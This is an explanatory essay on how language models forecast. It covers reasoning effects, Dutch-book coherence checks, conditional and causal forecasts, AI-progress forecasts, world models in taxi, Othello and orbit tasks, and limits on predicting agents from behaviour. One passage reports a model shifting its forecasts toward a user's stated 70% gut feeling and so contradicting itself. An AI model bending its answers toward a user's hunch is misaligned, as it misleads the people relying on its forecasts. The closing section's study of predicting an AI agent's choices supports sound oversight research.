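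A match on 67% of questions is hard to interpret without knowing how often reasoned answers match each other. In the smaller model, at the temperature used for the experiments, fewer than 66% of reasoned forecasts gave the most common answer to their question. If the larger model varies as much, a forced answer may agree with the most common reasoned answer about as often as another reasoned answer would, which would strengthen the case that reasoning adds little. But a third of the forced answers differed, so the model had not settled every forecast before reasoning.

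Two methods can also reach the same answer independently. A person may guess the likely winner of an election at a glance, reach the same conclusion after an hour of study, and still rely on the study. Changing the reasoning partway through and checking whether the answer changes with it would test the reasoning's influence more directly.

In an earlier study, *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the task. They could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the models' activations well before the written reasoning revealed them, especially on easy questions. The two studies share some authors, so the earlier one isn't independent support.

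Other forecasting research gives mixed results on how much reasoning helps. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that asking for a chain of thought did not significantly improve accuracy, and that asking for Bayesian reasoning reduced it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a similar instruction lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%, but Qwen3 gained about five points from its built-in reasoning mode. Metaculus's bots also did better with more reasoning. The Eternis model's small gain may therefore be specific to that model or to its short factual questions.

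Sarfati and colleagues found a practical use for the forced answers. From one forced pass, they took the model's eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1, and measured how widely they were spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

This measure of spread is zero if one answer has all the probability and about 2.08 if all eight answers are equally likely. With reasoning, the model answered 56% of questions correctly in the third with the lowest spread, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the third with the highest. A classifier using this and similar measures determined when the model could skip its reasoning, which cut token use by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

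On the questions with the widest spread, the prompt contained the correct answer only 5% of the time, so the researchers suggest searching for more news instead of reasoning for longer. They didn't test this, but in *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) found that letting six models search news from before the forecast date raised their accuracy on questions about past events from 58.7% without tools to 68.8%. Having the models work through a causal graph instead gave 56.6%.

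## Whether forecasts on linked questions fit together

A single forecast reveals little about a model's picture of the world, because the model can arrive at a good probability by copying a market price or by knowing how often such events happen. Sets of related forecasts reveal more, because if the answers all come from one coherent picture of what might happen, they should obey the rules of probability, even when the model gives each answer in a separate conversation.

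Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of not passing. If it treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model loses ten cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities rules out a Dutch book if and only if it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution fits all of it.

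Conditional forecasts have to fit too. If a model gives event $A$ a probability of 0.5, and $B$ a probability of 0.6 if $A$ happens, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$$

If the model gives 0.4 instead, a bettor can stake 30 cents on $A$ at the model's odds, agreeing in advance to put any payout on $B$. If $A$ happens, the 30 cents become 60, and if $B$ happens too, the 60 become a dollar. The bettor has paid 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if both events happen, and can sell the same bet to the model for 40 cents.

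### Turning violations into a score

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such rules into an automatic test. A language model takes questions from forecasting sites and news articles and writes related ones, such as the opposite of a question, a paraphrase, or a version that depends on another event. The forecaster answers each separately. Its score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. For an event with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $q$, this is

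$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

For probabilities of 60% and 50%, which should total 100%, $V$ is about 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but $V$ is 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks on opposites for questions from forecasting sites. It also failed 56% of the checks on paraphrases, which only require giving the same answer twice. Much of its inconsistency may therefore have come from unstable answers rather than a failure to see how the questions were related.

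Across the forecasters they tested, Paleka and colleagues measured how closely inconsistency went with a worse Brier score:

| Correlation with Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

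The combined score predicts accuracy only slightly better than exam results do, so it may mostly reflect a model's general ability. The conditional check looks much more informative, but it is the best of ten checks, and the researchers caution that they tested few forecasters.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked all the implications of a set of forecasts at once. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. The ranges overlapped, so the answers constrained each other. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, when their sum is only 78.33%. The score is again a guaranteed profit, this time per dollar staked. It also has a simpler meaning:

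$$\ell(p) = \min_{r}\,\max_i\,|p_i - r_i|$$

Here $r$ ranges over all coherent sets of probabilities, so $\ell$ is the furthest one would have to move any forecast to make the whole set coherent. In the example, moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points is enough.

The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose forecasts needed adjustments of about 20 points. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training. A model that had memorised them would be both coherent and accurate, which could have strengthened the correlation.

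Random variation can't explain much of GPT-OSS-120B's remaining incoherence, because the model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time. Irrelevant remarks increased the incoherence by up to a factor of ten. The largest increase came when a user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but mentioned a gut feeling of about 70%. A model that moves towards 70% on both an event and its opposite will contradict itself. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning also increased incoherence.

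When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. This may not mean the model had a coherent picture, since a model that can see all its answers can simply make them add up. The single-prompt format may also help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested questions reliably. It is also easier to recognise that two events exclude each other than to give them probabilities that fit to within a few points.

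### Coherent and wrong

Coherent forecasts need only describe some possible world, which may not resemble this one. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. Answering 50% to every question would pass Paleka and colleagues' checks on opposites and paraphrases, but it would fail with three mutually exclusive outcomes, because their probabilities would add up to 150%.

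Repairing an incoherent set therefore guarantees only a small benefit. Changing 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% improves the average Brier score over the two questions by 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the forecast of 55% is worse than the original 60%. The repair removes the contradiction but doesn't show which forecast was mistaken. When Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o mini's forecasts in a similar way, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

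In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried to find the mistake by using the forecaster's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each ForecastBench question, and GPT-5.1 researched and answered all of them separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts together.

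| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on nested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer with the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Minimal change that makes the set consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model reconciling the forecasts without training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation of this kind but made the forecasts less accurate. Without the reasoning, the trained reviewer's gain fell to 2.7%, so GPT-5.1 had apparently found evidence for some questions but failed to use it on closely related ones. However, running the forecaster ten times produced over two-thirds of the full gain, so some of the reviewer's improvement may also come from the additional research.

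Improving a model's accuracy may help its consistency more than improving its consistency helps its accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. The model then violated fewer of Paleka and colleagues' rules, although the training hadn't targeted consistency.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Decisions often depend on how one event bears on another. Whether the American stock market reaches a record high probably has nothing to do with whether Spain wins the World Cup, but it has a lot to do with whether there is a recession. The original version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well forecasters judge such links by pairing questions and asking for the probability of every combination of outcomes. The paired questions had no expert human baseline because superforecasters'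 time was too expensive.

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. They said the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed partly to misunderstand the task. They expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. This is an informal account of older systems, and the Institute is preparing a fuller test.

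Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in the 2026 US elections would harm the economy. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad whoever wins.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is bad before the election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is and 20% if it isn't. A bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later and a good one has a 20% chance, regardless of the winner. (These numbers are invented.) Then

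$$P(\text{bad later} \mid \text{win}) = 0.8\times0.7 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.60$$

$$P(\text{bad later} \mid \text{loss}) = 0.2\times0.7 + 0.8\times0.2 = 0.30$$

Both conditional forecasts are correct, and the probability of a bad economy is twice as high if the Democrats win. But if a coin toss decided the election, the probability would be 45% either way, because the result has no effect on the economy. The earlier state of the economy is a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

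The Institute's staff suggested adding such factors to the forecast. Ten yes-or-no factors give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, which is impractical for people but manageable for a program. This works only if the list includes the important confounders, and Astral Codex Ten knew of no studies testing how well it does. The company FutureSearch offers a more limited feature. According to its documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its system forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single process to keep the two answers coherent. The 60% and 30% in the election example are already coherent, so this feature would not reveal the confounding.

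### Replaying a saved game

Researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing, which they cannot do with a real event such as an election. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts its state at turns 90 to 270. For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, gave one civilisation a republican government or 500 extra gold, and let the game continue. This gives an answer to $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$, the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$, rather than $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of $Y$ when someone only observes $X$.

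Each model made one forecast without knowing about the change and another knowing about it, and the researchers scored both against the altered game. All nine models scored better on average when they knew. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is a low standard, because a model told that a treasury has just gained 500 gold can raise its forecast for that treasury without understanding the game's economy.

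To check that the models weren't just reacting to the word "if", Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to its usual 0.169, whereas the real change of government raised it to 0.360. They infer from this that the model responded to the content of the condition. But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, so the control doesn't show that it responded correctly.

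Lee and colleagues call these causal tests a demonstration, and they haven't yet released the questions about $P(Y \mid X)$ needed to compare conditional with causal forecasting. Ordinary forecasts of the game were also poor, with Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313. The models could read the state of the game, since they answered questions about turn 60 almost perfectly, but they badly underestimated how often things would go wrong. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended below the model's 10th-percentile forecast.

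### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a hard test of whether forecasts fit together, because one development, such as a faster way to train models, would affect the answers to many questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. The published records, which mostly cover human forecasters, are more mixed.

Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, in a tournament the institute ran, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI developments that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. Low averages like these can be consistent with good calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred events will have given only 10% to the ten or so that happen. Judging the superforecasters also requires their forecasts of developments that didn't occur.

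Forecasts for 2025 were too low on some measures but not on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. It suggests that some forecasters didn't extrapolate existing trends and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the combined 2025 forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. One forecaster in the same survey, writing in Planned Obsolescence, reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

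The Hindustan Times reported that a bot won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. Metaculus forecasters had given this a 15% chance while the contest was running. According to Astral Codex Ten, they had also given a 95% chance to a bot winning some edition before 2030, so the reported win settles both questions. The two forecasts were coherent, since the later deadline had the higher probability, but their squared errors were 0.72 and 0.0025. The 15% forecast was too low in hindsight, though an event with a 15% chance is not a great surprise.

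Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute considered parity likely, but Good Judgment rejected the comparison with human forecasts from 2024. Parity would also not be enough to fulfil the survey forecast, which was about beating the score. Astral Codex Ten's example of an underestimate is a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics during 2026. That forecast is hard to score quickly because a claimed proof counts only once mathematicians have accepted it.

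### One error or a failing method

Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten see no special problem in the misses since 2022. They regard them as one large error and think future errors could as easily go the other way. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a forecaster who underestimates the common trend will be wrong on many questions at once. If the average correlation between questions is 0.5, twenty questions contain about as much evidence as two independent ones.

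Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened and adjust slightly, which works badly if progress follows a steep trend. They might do better to extrapolate the trend from a general idea, such as the regular improvement of models with more computing power. If this view is right, forecasts will stay too low until forecasters change their method. Epoch AI's explanation for Cybench supports it a little, but the accurate forecasts on other benchmarks don't. The results for revenue and benchmarks also fit poorly with a single underestimated trend, since the forecaster in Planned Obsolescence was too high on one and too low on the other.

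*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reports that over nine months both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact. One upward revision is compatible with either view. But if forecasters kept revising upward, they could anticipate the next revision and should make it immediately.

The Institute's staff said that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't correct forecasts that seem too slow. The model raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies. Fast progress should make some things less likely, such as a current benchmark still being useful in three years. The staff described this in a conversation, not a published experiment, but it would be easy to test with questions whose answers should move in opposite directions.

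The rules of probability alone might not detect the problem. Let $F$ be fast progress, with a probability of 20%, and $Y$ some outcome to which the model gives 30%. If assuming $F$ raises $Y$ to 50%, the model must give $Y$ a probability of 25% without $F$, because

$$0.2\times0.50 + 0.8\times0.25 = 0.30$$

A model could satisfy this equation for every question while raising all its estimates by the same crude amount, so its conditional forecasts also need to be checked against what happens. One way is to choose conditions that will soon resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* used interviews with experts to produce questions resolving by 2030, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, these questions were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.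 A researcher could ask a model such questions, wait for them to resolve, and check whether its long-term forecast changes as it predicted.

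## Models that predict well without an accurate world model

A model can make accurate and mutually consistent forecasts even if it is wrong about how the world works. Researchers can test for this most easily in small artificial worlds whose rules they know. They train a model from scratch to predict what comes next, then check whether it has learned a world model, an internal representation of that world's structure that supports predictions beyond the training cases.

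### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned records of taxi rides in Manhattan into a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes through it in several ways, including shortest routes and random walks, and wrote each route as a line of text giving the origin, the destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "north-east". They then trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next move.

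The models did well on the usual tests of whether they had learned the city. Their top-ranked move was almost always legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

But a model can choose legal moves without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

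They therefore designed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The score is the share of cases in which the model accepts the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the model has to identify continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes.

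They also tested detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal move from which the taxi could still reach its destination.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next move is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision / recall | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
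| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of moves | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of moves | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of moves | 0% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes was very accurate on its usual routes but not when it had to leave them. Anyone who had seen only those routes would have badly misjudged how it would handle a closed road.

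The model trained on random walks did much better, but it still failed half the compression tests. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of its routes, keeping to the real map wherever they could. This map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes, at the rate the model made them, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't seem to explain the impossible streets. They concluded that the model's world model was incoherent.

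### Information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses

Earlier research on the board game Othello had suggested that models do learn world models. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on lists of moves. Vafa and colleagues report that these models did well at choosing legal moves, and that probes could recover the position of the pieces from the models' activations, although the training text never showed a board.

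Two of these Othello models differed sharply on the stricter tests, although the older tests, including the probe, had shown little difference between them. The model trained on artificial games did well and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as it was forced into a detour.

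A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it to choose its output. This is also true of probes of forecasting models. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, ran this kind of test on the taxi model trained on random walks. They averaged its activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave them a direction for every intersection. They chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. While the taxi was at X, they subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's. The model then made the right move for T in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 8.0% when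 they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

So the model uses its representation of where it is. The evidence that it uses other information in its activations is weaker. A linear formula could recover the latitude and longitude of intersections from the activations almost perfectly ($R^2=0.988$, where $R^2$ is the share of variation explained), but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

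The researchers also found that the model represents the streets. Its representations of individual intersections gave exactly the right set of legal moves in 99.4% of cases. When the researchers inserted the direction representing an intersection and gave the model a move, the direction representing the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

### How a model with a good map gets lost

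If the model has an accurate map, something else must cause its bad routes. Beckmann and colleagues propose that it loses track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the representation of another intersection can become active and make the model more likely to choose a move that is illegal at the taxi's real position.

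This happens most when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations are rare in the random walks used for training, which start nine moves from the destination. The routes used to reconstruct the map, however, covered a median distance of 32 moves. Detours have a similar effect because they repeatedly send the taxi away from its destination.

Failing the compression test doesn't necessarily mean that the model confuses its location. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, and could decode the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. The model still failed the test on 94 pairs, but the errors came later, on long and unusual continuations.

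They tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but the remaining failures suggest that it is incomplete.

The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. In the smaller of these, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections, compared with 99.6% in the model trained on random walks, and editing the model's representation of its position rarely worked. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the current intersection 91% of the time in a model also trained on shortest routes, so a high average probe score can be misleading. Even the models with poor maps represented the direction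 of the destination and used it to navigate.

Knowing that the model has a map is therefore not enough to predict where the taxi will go. The model trained on random walks has a good map, but whether it follows a legal route also depends on how reliably it tracks the taxi's location.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained the orbits with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

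In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the system's current state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this state when it learned something new. They made 100 small datasets, each containing 100 points on various orbits. Each point was labelled with a number calculated from the state, using a different formula for each dataset. They finetuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions on new orbits.

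The copies often gave different predictions for points with similar states, and similar predictions for points with very different states. If the model generalised from the state, each copy should have given similar predictions for two points with nearly the same state.

The second test concerned gravity directly. The force between a planet and its sun follows

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers finetuned the model to predict this force in our own solar system, giving it the correct answer for 1% of the points, and its other predictions were poor. They then finetuned it on a larger set of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find what law its predictions followed. On five samples of solar systems the search returned five different formulas, including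 $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. A comparison model that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

This comparison was uneven because the transformer had to infer the masses, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the finetuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a wrong formula.

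They applied the same kind of test to Othello, where the state is the board. Their transformer usually chose legal moves, but training on Othello had not made it generalise by board position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they finetuned an Othello model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. They suggest that such models group boards by which moves are legal.

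That grouping doesn't by itself rule out an accurate world model. Beckmann and colleagues found it in the taxi model too, where intersections with the same legal moves had similar representations. The grouping made the model more robust, because confusing two such intersections often still led to a legal move.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each treated as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, since a linear formula recovered the coordinates from its token representations with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Without an accurate measure of distance, a model will struggle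 to calculate a force that depends on it.

Liu and colleagues trained models on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make long predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions the models were given, and used probes to look for the gravitational force and for measurements of the elliptical orbit, such as its length and width.

| Positions the model could see | Probe accuracy for force ($R^2$) | Probe accuracy for the ellipse ($R^2$) |
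|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models with a short history learn Newton's approach, while models with a long history fit an ellipse and continue along it. The models with a longer history also predicted better, so anyone choosing the more accurate model would have chosen the one that represented force less precisely.

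These results show that a transformer can represent gravitational force, but not that it uses that representation to make predictions. The sun's mass was fixed in these simulations, so two successive positions determine a planet's whole orbit, and both kinds of quantity could be calculated from the input in either case. The researchers didn't edit the representations to see which one changed the forecast. Their simulations were also simpler than the original ones.

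The two approaches can give the same predictions for every ordinary orbit but different ones when something unusual happens. If a collision knocked a planet off course, a model that calculated forces could still predict its path from its new position and velocity. A model that fitted an ellipse to the last hundred positions would make errors because some of those positions came from before the collision. Liu and colleagues expect only the force-based approach to generalise to very different situations, but they didn't test this.

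### What past behaviour reveals about choices after a change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat this as a general problem. They ask what an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can conclude about its decisions in another. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors.
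- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the original environment.
- The observer has data on the outcomes of all these decisions, including how much utility they produced.

A belief here is any probability that follows from the agent's causal model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The causal model is a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and the theorem does not cover what happens inside the agent.

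Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and aims to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but the observer can't tell them apart and sees only each patient's blood pressure, treatment and result. Doctors now plan to give everyone a second drug that brings their blood pressure to normal. The table shows two causal models the AI might have:

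| Kind of patient | Blood pressure before the drug | Works before the drug, both models | Works after the drug, model 1 | Works after the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | High | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | High | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | High | Neither | B | A |
| **Success rate** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

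Before the change, the two models make identical predictions, all of them correct, and both lead the AI to prefer B. After the change, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, while an AI with model 2 switches to A. No amount of data from before the change can show which model the AI has.

The data do limit what the AI can believe. The drug doesn't affect the 40% of patients who already had normal blood pressure. Among them, B always works and A works for half, so among all patients B succeeds at least 40% of the time and A at least 20%. The AI could believe anything about the other 60%. B's expected success rate after the change is therefore between 40% and 100%, and A's is between 20% and 80%. B's advantage over A is between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1.0-0.2=0.8$. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

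Let $z$ be the value that the change imposes, in this case normal blood pressure. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the theorem says that the observer can rule out A if and only if

$$P_B(z,\text{success}) > P_A(z,\text{success}) + 1 - P_A(z)$$

Each term is a share of all patients in the original environment, and its subscript shows which treatment they received. The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from B after the change, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. In the example, 0.4 is less than $0.2+0.6=0.8$, so the observer can't rule out A. If B still always worked for patients with normal blood pressure and A worked for half of them, the observer could rule out A once more than two-thirds of patients had normal blood pressure before the change. An agent is easier to predict after a change if the new conditions were already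 common before it.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever it fails, there are two causal models that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite choices, so no method that uses only these data can determine which one the agent has.

### What narrows or widens the bounds

The most direct remedy is to observe the agent in more environments. If the agent has also learned the treatments' effects in a trial where everyone took the second drug, the observer can use those results to remove the uncertainty. If a change affects several variables at once, experiments on some of them can still narrow the bounds.

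Knowledge of the causal structure can also help. Suppose the observer and the AI both know that patients whose blood pressure becomes normal because of the drug respond like those who already had normal blood pressure. The AI would then expect B to work for everyone and A to work for half, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind, which holds only after accounting for another measured variable, also tightens the bounds in their example.

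Other uncertainties widen them:

| What the observer knows | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its goal is known | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI may have a different goal, which a success satisfies at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
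| Something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers were above zero. In the last row, past behaviour gives no information about which treatment the AI will prefer.

It is less clear how well the theorem applies to actual language models. A conference poster by Bellot and colleagues lists conditions under which an agent counts as having a causal world model, such as the ability to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes. The orbit model, which seemed to follow a different law in each sample, might not meet them. If an agent uses unrelated rules in different situations, the observer can't assume its choices will stay within the bounds.

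An observer who wants to infer a model's behaviour from its predictions should ask about the changed situation. The medical AI's forecasts for ordinary patients would be perfect under either causal model, so they couldn't help the observer predict its behaviour after the change. But if it also forecast success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B once everyone had taken the drug, the observer would expect it to choose B. Such forecasts would add to the evidence from past behaviour, though Bellot and colleagues don't analyse them. They would help only if the AI reported its beliefs accurately and acted on them. A small trial with the second drug could test this by comparing what the AI predicted with what it then prescribed.
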